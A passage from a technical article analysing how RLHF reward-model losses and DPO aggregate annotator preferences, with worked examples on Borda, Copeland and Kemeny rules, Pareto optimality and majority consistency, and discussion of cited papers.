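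The losses differ in how large a majority they can override. Suppose a share p of the annotators ranks a ≻ b ≻ c and the rest rank b ≻ c ≻ a.

| Loss | Result at p = 60% | a comes first alone when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | b leads by 0.31 | 66.7% |
| Squared | b leads by 0.13 | 66.7% |
| Hinge | a and b tie | 66.7% |
| Plackett–Luce | b leads by 0.49 | 69.2% |
| Exponential | b leads by 0.22 | 70.7% |

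The leads are on different scales, so only their direction is comparable.

### The same losses with linear rewards

Ge and colleagues' theorem on linear rewards covers the squared, hinge and exponential losses, so any of them can reverse a unanimous preference. The squared loss qualifies because it is strictly convex, the hinge loss because it is convex and never rises as the winner's lead grows, and the exponential loss because it has both properties. Hollender and Kraiczy's extension to polynomial rewards requires a strictly convex, differentiable loss, so it covers the squared and exponential losses but not the hinge loss.

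For the squared loss, the best θ has an explicit formula. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* notes that IPO becomes ordinary linear regression when the policy's log-probabilities are linear in the features. For a linear reward with a target lead of one point, the solution is

θ = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ**1**,

where each row of X is the winner's features minus the loser's, and **1** is a column of ones. In the three-annotator example, this gives θ ≈ (0.158, 0.097). The reward of c′ is −0.0011, below the zero reward of c, although all three annotators prefer c′.

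The squared loss can cause this mistake even without disagreement. If the third annotator is removed, the other two agree on every pair. The Bradley–Terry loss then approaches zero as θ grows in a direction that ranks every pair correctly. The squared loss penalizes leads above one point, so it keeps θ at about (0.491, 0.263) and still scores c′ 0.0036 below c. Hollender and Kraiczy showed that this kind of limit on θ could cause a reversal with a single annotator.

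Evenly spread comparisons also protect unanimity under these losses. Hollender and Kraiczy's theorem for uniform directions and equal lengths covers the hinge and exponential losses. It excludes the squared loss, which rises when the winner leads by too much, but the direct calculation for Bradley–Terry still applies. Since (1 − g)² = 1 + g² − 2g, the loss splits in the same way, and the best θ has the same direction as before.

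Ge and colleagues' theorem applies directly to Plackett–Luce only when the rankings contain two responses, because the loss on a longer ranking is not a sum of separate losses on pairs. A slightly modified version of the three-annotator example shows that a fit to longer rankings can also override a unanimous preference. In this version, c′ moves from (−0.01, 0.005) to the opposite side of c, at (0.01, −0.005). Two annotators have the vector (1, 0), and the third has (−1, −3). Their rankings are the same as before, and all three still prefer c′ to c. Fitting log w(y) = θ·φ(y) to the full rankings gives θ ≈ (0.053, 0.772) and a reward of −0.0033 for c′, which is below c's reward of 0.

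Whether a loss fails at the old or the new position depends on where it places b between c and a. c′ scores above c at the old position only if b is more than three quarters of the way from c to a, and at the new position only if b is less than three quarters of the way.

| Loss | Position of b when c′ coincides with c | Position of c′ at which the fit reverses the preference |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 59% | (−0.01, 0.005) |
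| Squared | 60% | (−0.01, 0.005) |
| Exponential | 60% | (−0.01, 0.005) |
| Plackett–Luce | 96% | (0.01, −0.005) |
| Hinge | 100% | (0.01, −0.005) |

Switching from one of these losses to another can therefore repair one unanimous preference and break another.

### Counting disagreements: the Kemeny rule

The 0–1 loss is 1 for each recorded comparison that the reward orders wrongly and 0 for the rest, whatever the size of the reward gap. Minimizing it gives the Kemeny rule, which picks the ranking that disagrees with the fewest of the annotators' comparisons. In the five-annotator example, a ≻ b ≻ c disagrees with four of the fifteen comparisons and b ≻ a ≻ c with five, so a comes first. *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* notes that the Kemeny rule is also a maximum-likelihood method for rankings drawn from a Mallows model.

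*Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) argues that a reward model only needs to get the order of responses right. It calls agreement with the annotations "order consistency" and treats the Bradley–Terry loss as one way of pursuing it. Its guarantee assumes that one true utility underlies the annotators' choices. When annotators disagree about values, achieving one of these aims may not achieve the other, as the five-annotator example shows.

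Sun and colleagues instead use a classifier that predicts from a response alone whether it won its comparison. With free scores, complete data and the usual cross-entropy loss, the classifier's best prediction for each response is the share of its comparisons that it won. This share is the response's Borda score, so the classifier also ranks b first.

The 0–1 loss is not convex, so Ge and colleagues' theorem does not cover it. They define linear Kemeny as the rule that minimizes this loss over linear rewards, and prove that it satisfies pairwise majority consistency. The majority ranking has the fewest disagreements on every pair, so linear Kemeny returns it whenever a linear reward can express that ranking. It also satisfies separability for whole rankings, because merging two datasets adds their disagreements.

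However, linear Kemeny can violate Pareto optimality. Ge and colleagues' example has six annotators and twenty responses with seven features. The responses test seven inequalities between the components of θ, which form a cycle:

θ₁ > θ₂ > θ₃ > θ₄ > θ₅ > θ₆ > θ₇ > θ₁.

No θ can satisfy all seven inequalities. One pair of responses tests the first, and all six annotators agree with it. Each of the other six is tested by a group of three responses, which gives three pairs, and five of the six annotators agree with it.

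Breaking the first inequality, which is unanimous, adds six disagreements. Breaking any other reverses three pairs, each decided by five votes to one, which adds four disagreements per pair and twelve in total. Linear Kemeny therefore breaks the first inequality and ranks the second response above the first, although all six annotators rank the first response above all the others. This violates both Pareto optimality and majority consistency. The example shows that linear Kemeny is not Pareto optimal, although An and colleagues list it as such.

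Ge and colleagues also consider allowing only rankings that respect every unanimous preference. This restores Pareto optimality, but the rule still violates majority consistency. It also loses separability, because merging two datasets can remove a unanimous preference that constrained one of them, which allows a ranking that the rule had excluded.

Computation is another obstacle, because finding a Kemeny ranking is NP-hard in general. The only method Ge and colleagues give for the linear version is to check every ranking, which takes exponential time. An and colleagues propose a smooth substitute whose loss is σ(−g/τ) when the winner leads by g. It approaches the 0–1 loss as τ shrinks. Developers can minimize it by gradient descent, but it is not convex, so training may stop short of the best solution.

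## Direct preference optimization

DPO fits the Bradley–Terry model through the implicit reward β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), so most of the earlier results carry over. However, the policy, rather than a reward model, now limits which scores the fit can produce. The fitted scores also rank responses by how much training raises their probability, which can differ from ranking them by the probability itself.

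### Deriving the loss

For a fixed prompt and reward r, the second stage of RLHF looks for the policy π that maximizes

Σ_y π(y) r(y) − β Σ_y π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y)).

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of π from the reference policy, which is zero when the two policies are equal and positive otherwise.

To find the best policy, Rafailov and colleagues define

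π\*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ_y π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β).

The normalizer Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(y) = β log(π\*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z.

Substituting this for r(y) in the objective turns it into

β log Z − β Σ_y π(y) log(π(y)/π\*(y)).

The first term does not depend on π. The remaining sum is the divergence of π from π\*, so the objective is highest when π = π\*.

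For any policy π, the formula for r(y) also gives a reward for which π is optimal, β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) plus the constant β log Z. Computing the constant would require a sum over every possible response, but the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the constant cancels. DPO therefore replaces r with this implicit reward in the usual loss and adjusts the policy directly.

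The derivation assumes that the policy class contains π\*. Rafailov and colleagues state the derivation for a class containing every distribution over responses, but a neural network with a fixed number of parameters cannot represent every distribution.

### The Borda order with an unrestricted policy

Suppose the policy can be any distribution and the reference policy gives every response some probability. For any scores r assigned independently to each response, the policy proportional to π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) has implicit reward gaps equal to the gaps in r. DPO can therefore reach the same gaps as a reward model that scores each response independently, with the same loss. With complete data and a finite optimum, DPO ranks responses by Borda score, respects every unanimous preference and can overrule majorities. Gölz and colleagues use this equivalence to extend their results on lost average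 value from RLHF to DPO.

In the five-annotator example, the implicit reward of b is about 0.305 higher than that of a. β and the reference policy don't change this gap, only how it translates into probabilities. With a uniform reference policy and Rafailov and colleagues' default of β = 0.1, b gets about 95.5% of the probability and the Condorcet winner a gets about 4.5%.

These percentages assume that a, b and c are the only possible responses. The DPO loss depends only on the ratios between the probabilities of compared responses, so an unrestricted policy could, without changing the loss, move most of its probability to a response that nobody had compared. Two-stage training with free scores would have to assign that response a reward before training the policy.

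### Relative gains and final probabilities

Halpern and colleagues state the policy result in terms of the ratio π/π_ref. A response with a higher Borda score has a higher ratio, but it can still be less probable under π than a lower-scoring response if π_ref gives the lower-scoring one a much higher probability. The table applies this to the five-annotator example.

| β | Reference probabilities of a, b, c | Trained probabilities of a, b, c |
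|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 38%, 51%, 11% |
| 0.1 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 4.5%, 95.5%, almost 0 |
| 0.1 | 98%, 1%, 1% | 82%, 18%, almost 0 |
| 1 | 10%, 10%, 80% | 21%, 29%, 50% |

In the third row, b gains at the expense of a, but a remains far more likely. A developer who looked only at the most common answer would think the policy had followed the majority. In the last row, c is still the most common response, although all five annotators prefer b to it. The implicit reward of b is higher than that of c, so this result is consistent with Pareto optimality as defined for rewards. However, respecting unanimity in the reward is not enough to make the policy produce the unanimously preferred response more often than the alternative.

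The guarantee can also be weak. With a hundred responses, a unanimous preference guarantees a reward gap of only 0.04. At β = 0.1, that gap multiplies the odds of the preferred response by about 1.5.

*Aggregation*, a chapter of an online Stanford textbook, describes π/π_ref as proportional to the Borda score, but the two only rank the alternatives in the same order. The Borda score of b is 1.17 times that of a, while with β = 0.1, π/π_ref is about 21 times as large for b as for a. The chapter also lists a correct Bradley–Terry model as one of the conditions for the result, but the two orders agree even without it.

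### When annotators have different rewards

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, study DPO when annotators belong to several types, each making Bradley–Terry choices based on its own reward function. Their target is the policy that is optimal for the average reward across annotators. They prove that DPO instead learns a policy π whose ratio π/π_ref ranks responses by Borda score, computed against responses drawn from the distribution that supplied the comparisons.

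The standard derivation fails because averaging rewards and averaging choices give different results. In one of their examples, two equally common types value three responses as follows.

| | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First type | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Second type | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

Response y₁ beats y₂ in 49.8% of comparisons, rather than the 38% that the average rewards would imply, because each type almost always chooses its own favorite. This vote is so close that comparisons with y₃ can determine the order of y₁ and y₂. When y₁ and y₂ appear equally often, raising the share of y₃ among the sampled responses from 2% to 4% changes DPO's top-ranked response from y₂ to y₁. More data would not help, since the calculation already assumes unlimited comparisons.

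In another example, one type values short, medium and long summaries at 0, 1 and 4, another at 4, 1 and 0, and a third at 0, 1 and 0. Short and long summaries have the highest average reward, but DPO favors medium ones, which Shirali and colleagues call the promotion of mediocrity. DPO follows the majority here, because medium summaries win 50.3% of the votes against each alternative and are the Condorcet winner. With a uniform reference and β = 0.1, DPO produces medium summaries 36% of the time, while the optimal policy for the average reward produces them less than 2% of the time.

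Whether this counts against DPO depends on whether the average is the right target. Shirali and colleagues defend the average by ruling out alternatives. Adding a constant to one type's rewards does not change that type's choices, but it can change which type is worst off, so a rule that helps the worst-off type could give different answers for the same preferences. They prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums of the types' rewards avoid this problem, and equal weight per person is the natural choice among them. They accept that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

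To see how much the sampled alternatives matter, they estimated each group's rewards from its answers to 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions, then computed Borda scores under different sampling distributions. Changing the distribution could change the ranking for 306 questions, about 20%, and the top answer for 136. For half of those 306 questions, moving less than 23% of the sampling probability away from a uniform distribution was enough to change the ranking. This suggests that the sensitivity also occurs outside invented examples. But the respondents did not compare pairs of answers, so the results depend on the model that converted their answers into rewards.

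No method can learn the order of the average rewards from anonymous comparisons alone, so Shirali and colleagues also consider data in which every type labels every pair. Let Δ_u be type u's reward for y minus its reward for y′. The probability that all types choose y, divided by the probability that all choose y′, is the product of exp(Δ_u) over the types, which equals exp(Σ_u Δ_u). When all k types agree, they therefore choose y with probability σ(k × the average of Δ_u). A DPO loss that uses only unanimous pairs and multiplies the implicit reward gap by k therefore recovers the optimal policy for the average reward.

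The method wastes data because it discards every pair on which the types disagree. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any DPO-like loss that recovers this policy must also discard these pairs. The proof also assumes that annotators' choices vary randomly around their true rewards. If we treated the five annotators with fixed rankings as five types, only the comparison of b with c would remain, leaving no data about a.

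### Why the Pareto failure carries over

An unrestricted policy respects unanimity, but a restricted one need not. Consider policies of the form

π_θ(y) = exp(θ·φ(y)) / Z(θ),

where φ(y) is a fixed feature vector and the reference is the member of this family with parameters θ₀. The implicit reward is

β log(π_θ(y)/π_ref(y)) = β(θ − θ₀)·φ(y) − β log(Z(θ)/Z(θ₀)).

The last term is the same for every response, so the implicit reward gap between a and b is

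β(θ − θ₀)·(φ(a) − φ(b)).

Let w = β(θ − θ₀). A linear reward with parameters w would produce the same gap. Every w corresponds to exactly one θ, and the DPO loss at θ equals the linear Bradley–Terry loss at w. The policy that minimizes the DPO loss therefore has parameters θ₀ + w*/β, where w* minimizes the linear Bradley–Terry loss. If the linear reward with parameters w* reverses a unanimous preference, so does DPO's implicit reward. Changing β or θ₀ cannot prevent this, because w* does not depend on either.

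Ge and colleagues' construction for linear rewards is thus also a counterexample for DPO. The same substitution works for policies proportional to π_ref(y) exp(g(y)), where g is a polynomial of limited degree, since multiplying g by β does not raise its degree. Hollender and Kraiczy's polynomial counterexamples therefore also apply to DPO.

In the three-annotator example, the best linear fit is w ≈ (0.337, 0.195). With a uniform reference and β = 0.1, the trained policy has θ ≈ (3.37, 1.95). It assigns probability 96.6% to a and 3.3% to b, and it lowers the odds of c′ over c by 2.4%, although all three annotators prefer c′. An unrestricted policy would multiply those odds by roughly 90,000. IPO would not prevent the reversal in this policy family, because minimizing its squared loss also gives c′ a lower score than c.

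The reference policy can hide the mistake. With θ₀ = (10, 30), c′ starts with a log-odds lead of 0.05 over c. Training moves the policy in the wrong direction and removes about half of this lead, but c′ is still slightly more probable at the end.

### Restricting the policy or the reward

In two-stage training, the reward class limits which scores the first stage can learn, and the policy class limits which distributions the second stage can produce from those scores. DPO has only a policy class, which limits both the scores and the distributions.

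Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, compare two-stage training with DPO when comparisons follow one true reward and training finds the exact optimum. If the reward class contains the true reward but the policy class does not contain the ideal policy, two-stage training is at least as good as DPO and sometimes better. If the policy class contains the ideal policy but the reward class does not contain the true reward, DPO has the advantage. If the reward class matches the implicit rewards of the policy class, the two perform equally well, because the first stage learns the same reward as DPO and DPO's policy is already optimal for that reward.

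The last result doesn't require annotators to share a true reward, so it also covers the three-annotator example. The next table shows how much training favors c′ over c in that example, measured as β times the change in log-odds. For two-stage training with free scores and a linear policy, the table assumes a uniform reference policy and a β large enough to keep the trained policy close to the reference.

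| Reward class | Policy class | Two-stage training | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free scores | Unrestricted | 1.14 | 1.14 |
| Linear | Unrestricted | −0.0024 | 1.14 |
| Free scores | Linear | −0.0023 | −0.0024 |
| Linear | Linear | −0.0024 | −0.0024 |

With free scores and a linear policy, the first stage scores c′ well above c, in line with every annotator's preference. But the policy cannot raise c′ without also changing the other responses, and the second stage lowers c′ slightly because the gain from raising a and b outweighs the loss. A policy can therefore violate a unanimous preference even when the reward model used to train it respects that preference.

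### Reversals with a single shared reward

Restricted policies can cause reversals even when annotators have no conflicting values. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, assume that all comparisons follow a Bradley–Terry model with one true reward. They prove that DPO then picks the implicit reward whose predictions are closest to the true preference probabilities, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. These weights can determine which response ranks first unless the policy class can produce the true reward gaps, in which case they do not matter.

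In their example, three new responses y₁, y₂ and y₃ have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, so y₂ is the best. The reference policy is uniform. The policy being trained has one parameter, θ, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to exp(θ), exp(−θ) and 1, so raising the probability of y₁ lowers that of y₂.

If most comparisons are between y₁ and y₃, the fit raises y₁ to match its wins over y₃, and y₂ falls as a result. The reversal occurs once this pair appears more than about 3.65 times as often as each of the other two pairs. These results are for β = 1.

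| Comparisons of y₁ with y₃, relative to each other pair | Probabilities of y₁, y₂, y₃ | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Equally many | 20%, 48%, 31% | 2.17 |
| Ten times as many | 47%, 21%, 32% | 1.90 |

The reference policy has an average reward of 2, so in the second case training makes the policy worse than when it started. Two-stage training with free scores would learn the true rewards from the same data and then raise the probability of y₂.

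This example is more closely related to the majority axioms than to the Pareto failure. A majority prefers y₂ to each alternative, and the policy could rank y₂ first with a negative θ, so DPO fails to put a Condorcet winner first even though the Bradley–Terry model is true. The example is not a Pareto failure because the annotators choose at random and so are not unanimous about any recorded pair. The reversal also disappears with equal numbers of comparisons, whereas in the three-annotator example it occurs even though all annotators compare all pairs equally often.

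Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which adds a trainable adjustment to the implicit reward of each response in the data. A penalty keeps these adjustments to the part of the reward that small changes in the policy cannot express, so the policy's parameters no longer have to fit that part. For large β, the method approaches the result of two-stage training with free scores.

That solves the problem in their example but not in the three-annotator example, where AuxDPO's target is the policy in the third row of the earlier table. That policy lowers c′ relative to c. The adjustments would absorb nearly all of the annotators' preference for c′, and developers discard the adjustments after training.

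### Policies that write one token at a time

The transfer proof assumes that a policy chooses once among whole responses, but a language model chooses one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and normalizes its probabilities at each step. Two responses to the same prompt share the first normalizer, but after they diverge, their normalizers differ and no longer cancel. The implicit reward of a whole response is therefore not generally linear in the parameters, even if only the final layer is trainable.

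It is approximately linear near the reference. Gopalan and colleagues use the approximation

β log(π_θ(y)/π_ref(y)) ≈ β(θ − θ₀)·∇log π_θ₀(y),

where ∇log π_θ₀(y) is the gradient of the response's log-probability with respect to the parameters. This gradient takes the place of the feature vector φ(y). If the best linear fit to these gradients is unique and reverses a unanimous preference, DPO's solution near the reference will do so too when β is large enough. At smaller values of β, the policy can move beyond the region where the approximation is accurate.

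Writing token by token also gives the policy more to learn than a reward model of the same size. Shi and colleagues point out that a reward model only has to score the finished response. To choose the first token well, the policy also has to reflect how good the likely continuations are, which depends on the reference policy as well as the reward. They prove that even when neither the reward model class nor the policy class is too restricted, there are tasks where the reward depends on only a few features. Reward learning can take advantage of this, while DPO needs many more comparisons to estimate the reward equally well.

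Dong and colleagues extend their decomposition of the excess loss and their lower bound based on Condorcet cycles to policies that generate text one token at a time. For these policies, the implicit reward is the sum of each token's contribution, which is computed from features of the text so far.

### Evidence from trained models

The proofs concern the minimum of a loss, which training a large model may not reach. Even at the minimum, the results describe the compared responses rather than the text the model will write for new prompts. Gopalan and colleagues cite earlier work showing that DPO can reduce the probability of the chosen response as long as the probability of the rejected one falls by a larger factor. The implicit reward gap can still be correct when this happens.

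Shi and colleagues tested their predictions with the 774-million-parameter language model GPT-2 Large, using an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and weakened the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. As predicted, two-stage training did better than an online version of DPO with the weak policy, and worse with the weak reward model. Because a single model defined the true reward, the experiment is evidence about restricted policy and reward classes, not about disagreement between annotators.

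The tests of AuxDPO are similar in this respect. After AuxDPO training on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, Llama-3.1-8B answered 39.3% of questions correctly on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. It scored 27.1% with DPO and 25.4% before preference training. The questions have correct answers, so a higher score does not show that AuxDPO handles conflicting or unanimous preferences better.

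Shirali and colleagues simulated disagreement by relabeling HH-RLHF with three types of user, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. They then trained Llama-3-8B on the result. When each comparison had a label from one random type, the reward model agreed with the average reward on 89.6% of test pairs, and DPO's implicit reward agreed with it on 67.4%. Training on labels that all three types agreed on raised these figures to 93.9% and 71.7%. These labels took more judgments per pair, however, because the researchers sampled all three types repeatedly until they agreed.

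The reward model and DPO differed by about 22 percentage points, five times the gain from using unanimous labels. With free scores and an unrestricted policy, the two methods would have learned the same order from the same data, so the difference must come from what the two models can represent, how training optimized them, or how they generalized to new pairs.

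## Training on majority labels

The fits so far used every annotator's choice on each pair. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent deployments instead keep only the majority's choice and treat the size of the majority as noise. With free scores and complete data, this change makes the Bradley–Terry fit rank any Condorcet winner first.

### Counting contests won

The derivation of the Borda ranking requires every pair to carry the same total weight. If the number of annotators is odd, majority labels give each pair exactly one comparison, so the derivation works with N = 1. A response's recorded wins then equal the number of other responses it beats in a majority vote. Ranking by this number is the Copeland rule, which Arthur Copeland proposed in 1951. Xiao and colleagues prove the equivalence and call the method Copeland RLHF.

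| Response | Wins with all five annotators' choices | Majority contests won |
|---|---|---|
| a | 6 | 2 |
| b | 7 | 1 |
| c | 2 | 0 |

In the five-annotator example, the order becomes a ≻ b ≻ c, as the majority axioms require, but the reward gaps keep growing. If the rewards of a, b and c are t, 0 and −t, the loss is 2 log(1 + e^(−t)) + log(1 + e^(−2t)), which falls toward zero as t grows. A penalty of (λ/2) Σ r(x)² stops the growth. The gap between a and b and the gap between b and c are then each about 1.76 with λ = 0.1 and 3.39 with λ = 0.01.

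This means the published proof doesn't cover any case with a Condorcet winner. Xiao and colleagues set the derivative of the loss to zero, which assumes that the best rewards are finite. Without the penalty, they are never finite when there is a Condorcet winner, because it never loses and so no chain of wins can lead to it. The conclusion still holds in these cases. With the penalty, a finite optimum exists and ranks the responses by number of wins. Without it, the loss approaches its lower limit only as the Condorcet winner's lead over every other response grows without bound.

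The Copeland rule respects unanimity for the same reason Borda count does. If everyone prefers a to b, then a beats b and every alternative that b beats.

An even number of annotators can produce ties, which Xiao and colleagues allow developers to break arbitrarily. Arbitrary tie-breaking can violate Pareto optimality. Suppose one annotator ranks a ≻ b ≻ c ≻ d and another ranks c ≻ d ≻ a ≻ b. Both prefer a to b, but a and b each tie with c and with d. If the tie-breaking favors c and d over a, but b over c and d, then b has two wins and a has one. Counting each tie as half a win for both sides avoids the problem.

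Near-duplicates can still affect the result when no Condorcet winner exists. In a three-way cycle where a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a, each response wins one contest, so all three tie. If everyone places a slightly worse copy of c just below c, then b and c have two wins each, while a still has one.

### The argument from single labels

Xiao and colleagues also argue that ordinary training already follows majority preferences. They start from the puzzle that RLHF works well in practice even though it violates most of the axioms that social choice theorists expect of a voting rule. They note that each pair usually has only one label, because a second label on every pair would double the cost of annotation.

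Formally, they assume that exactly one annotator compares any two responses to a prompt. Different annotators may label different pairs, and even a single annotator's choices may form a cycle. The recorded share of annotators who prefer a to b, P(a ≻ b), is then always 0 or 1, so each label is also the majority label for its pair. Under this assumption, they prove that the ordinary Bradley–Terry fit satisfies pairwise majority consistency and Condorcet consistency. The fit can still fail Pareto optimality as they define it for such data, because each label counts as unanimous and the labels can form a cycle.

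Dong and colleagues repeat the result along with its assumption, and the assumption matters a great deal. A single label records one annotator's choice, so the fit matches the majorities in the sample, which may differ from those in the population.

Suppose the five annotators' rankings describe a large population, and a different randomly drawn person labels each pair. Response a beats b and c with probability 0.6 each, while b always beats c. The fit puts a first only if a wins both of its comparisons, which happens 36% of the time. It puts b first whenever b beats a, which happens 40% of the time. In the remaining 24% of cases, the labels form a cycle. So a, the population's Condorcet winner, comes first less often than b.

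More labels per pair help, but slowly. The next table covers the case where developers draw a new person for each label and train on the majority label.

| Labels per pair | a first | b first | Three-way tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 40% | 24% |
| 5 | 47% | 32% | 22% |
| 25 | 72% | 15% | 13% |
| 101 | 96% | 2% | 2% |

Xiao and colleagues say the main limitation of Copeland RLHF is that it needs many more labelers and labels. They also say that ordinary RLHF's agreement with the majority axioms is "largely incidental" and results from limited budgets.

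Under the cited labeling instructions, one person instead ranks all the responses to a prompt. The labels for that prompt then reproduce that person's ranking, and so does a free-score fit. In the example, a would come first on 60% of prompts and b on 40%, depending on who happened to rank the responses.

### Shared parameters bring back the pooled loss

The theorem also assumes that scores can be set independently, as Nasipuri and colleagues note. In practice, a reward model shares its parameters across prompts, so it cannot fit every label separately. If a randomly chosen annotator labels each pair, the expected loss is again the loss averaged over all the annotators' choices. Halpern and colleagues therefore treat each label as a sample from the population's preferences.

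In a hypothetical dataset of 1,000 prompts, each prompt has one response of each type, a, b and c, and the reward model's features identify only the type. Each pair has one label from a random member of the same population. Type a beats b about 600 times and c about 600 times, while b beats c 1,000 times. These are the proportions in the five-annotator example, so the fit gives type b a reward about 0.31 higher than type a on every prompt, including the roughly 360 where a won both of its comparisons.

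Majority labels would help here by exaggerating the majority's share. In this example, a needs to win more than two thirds of its comparisons to come first. The majority of three labels favors a over b only 64.8% of the time, but the majority of five does so 68.3% of the time. Developers would therefore need five times as many judgments to put the Condorcet winner first, and only by a small margin.

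A reward model large enough to memorize every label could match the recorded majorities, but its rewards would also depend on who happened to label each pair. The argument from single labels is therefore a weak explanation of RLHF's success, which may come more from prompts where one response is clearly better and most people agree.

### Majority labels with a linear reward

Ge and colleagues prove that training on majority labels restores pairwise majority consistency for linear rewards. The result requires a loss ℓ(t), where t is the loser's reward minus the winner's, that never decreases as t grows and falls below ℓ(0) for some t. The loss doesn't have to be convex.

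Suppose some θ produces the majority ranking. Multiplying θ by ever larger numbers widens every gap in the majority's direction, so the loss on every pair approaches its lower limit. Any θ that produces a different ranking misorders or ties at least one pair. The loss on that pair is at least ℓ(0), so the total loss stays a fixed amount above its lower limit.

In the three-annotator example, the first two annotators' vector produces the majority ranking, so training on majority labels ranks c′ above c if θ can grow long enough. If a developer limits the length of θ to less than about 11.3, the Bradley–Terry fit still ranks c′ below c. That threshold is far above 0.39, the length of θ when fitted to all three annotators' choices.

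The theorem doesn't cover the squared loss. In this example, the majority labels match the choices of the first two annotators alone, and training on those choices with the squared loss still ranks c′ below c.

### Why majority directions are not enough

When the majorities form a ranking that no linear reward can express, or form no ranking at all, the theorem does not guarantee that the learned reward respects unanimous preferences. Ge and colleagues prove that every rule for learning linear rewards that uses only which response wins each majority vote can violate Pareto optimality, whether or not the rule minimizes a loss.

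Their construction has nine responses in four dimensions:

- p₁, p₂, p₃ and p₄, where pᵢ has the value 1 on feature i and 0 on the others;
- q₁, q₂, q₃ and q₄, where qᵢ has the value −1 on feature i and 0 on the others;
- s = (1/5, 1/5, 1/5, 1/5).

The rewards of pᵢ and qᵢ are θᵢ and −θᵢ, so one of these eight responses has a reward equal to the largest absolute value among the four components of θ. The reward of s is a fifth of the sum of the components, which is at most four fifths of that value. So s cannot come first unless θ is zero, in which case all the responses tie.

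Five annotators each rank one p response first, s second, the other three p responses next, and the four q responses last, in the reverse of the order they gave the p responses. A linear reward can produce any such ranking by giving one feature a weight of 1 and the others small, decreasing positive weights.

By majority vote, response s beats all the others, and every p beats every q. Among the p responses, p₁ beats p₂ and p₃, p₂ beats p₃ and p₄, p₃ beats p₄, and p₄ beats p₁. Each of these results among the p responses is reversed for the corresponding q responses.

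Since s cannot come first, the rule must rank some other response above it. If that response is a q, the choice violates a unanimous preference, because every annotator ranks s above every q. If it is a p, the choice is a violation under one of the following sets of rankings. Each sequence gives an annotator's ranking of the p responses, so 2134 means that p₂ comes first, then s, then p₁, p₃ and p₄.

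| Response the rule puts above s | Annotators' rankings in which all five prefer s to it |
|---|---|
| p₁ | 2134, 3124, 3241, 4123, 4123 |
| p₂ | 1234, 1234, 3241, 3241, 4123 |
| p₃ | 1234, 1234, 2341, 2341, 4123 |
| p₄ | 1234, 1234, 2413, 2413, 3412 |

All four rows produce the same majority results. In the first row, nobody ranks p₁ first, so everyone prefers s to p₁. A rule that uses only the majority results must give the same answer for every row, and any answer it gives violates a unanimous preference in at least one of them.

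The construction needs four dimensions. With only three p responses, if nobody ranked p₁ first, everyone would rank p₂ or p₃ first. At least half the annotators would then prefer the same one of these to s, so s would not beat it.

In their main text, Ge and colleagues describe this as a case where a majority ranking exists but no linear reward can express it. In fact no majority ranking exists here, because the p responses contain a cycle, but this mistake doesn't affect the proof. Their appendix gives an example that does fit the description, with seven responses in three dimensions. The response that wins every majority vote is at (1/4, 1/4, 1/4) and again cannot come first.

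With free scores, the Copeland rule would rank s first and respect unanimity in every row. The failure requires both linear rewards and the loss of information about majority sizes.

### Adding unanimity as a constraint

A rule can satisfy both axioms if its input also shows which preferences are unanimous. Ge and colleagues propose one called leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, which fills the ranking from the top. For each position, it goes through the remaining responses from most majority contests won to fewest, and picks the first one that some θ can place there while keeping the earlier positions and respecting every unanimous preference.

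In the nine-response example, s wins eight contests and p₁ and p₂ win six each. Since s can't come first, the choice is between p₁ and p₂. With the rankings in the first row of the table, everyone prefers s to p₁, so the rule puts p₂ first. With the rankings in the second row, the rule puts p₁ first. The two rows have the same majority results but different unanimous preferences.

If each annotator's ranking is linear, the rule can always return a ranking, because any one annotator's parameter vector respects every unanimous preference. Ge and colleagues prove that the rule then satisfies Pareto optimality, pairwise majority consistency and majority consistency. It also satisfies winner monotonicity, which means the top response stays on top if an annotator ranks it higher. So the two requirements that the pooled loss violates are compatible, at least when annotators' rankings are linear.

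The assumption is strong, because a linear reward can produce only a small share of the possible rankings when there are many more responses than features. Nasipuri and colleagues point out that if no θ respects every unanimous preference, the Copeland-based rule can't fill even the first position and returns nothing. Their method always returns a reward and solves only one linear program, while the Copeland-based rule may have to solve a number of linear programs that grows with the square of the number of responses.

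Ge and colleagues note that the rule needs only the majority results and the unanimous pairs, not complete rankings, and that developers could estimate both by sampling. But unanimity is hard to estimate from a few labels. With one label per pair, every recorded preference looks unanimous, so the rule would have to respect every label or return nothing. The rule also determines only the order of the responses. Reinforcement learning depends on the reward gaps too, so a developer would have to set those another way.

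### What the size of a majority tells

Majority labels make a narrow preference look as strong as a unanimous one. In the five-annotator example with λ = 0.1, the reward gap between a and b is 1.76, the same as between b and c, although the votes were 3–2 and 5–0. Reinforcement learning with a penalty weight of 0.1 would multiply the odds of a over b by about 40 million, even though two of the five annotators prefer b. DPO without further regularization would drive the probability of b toward zero for any β, because every pair now looks unanimous.

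When the majority is narrow, a single annotator can also reverse the result. If one of the three annotators who rank a first swapped a and b, b would win both of its comparisons, and this enormous preference for a would become an equally enormous preference for b.

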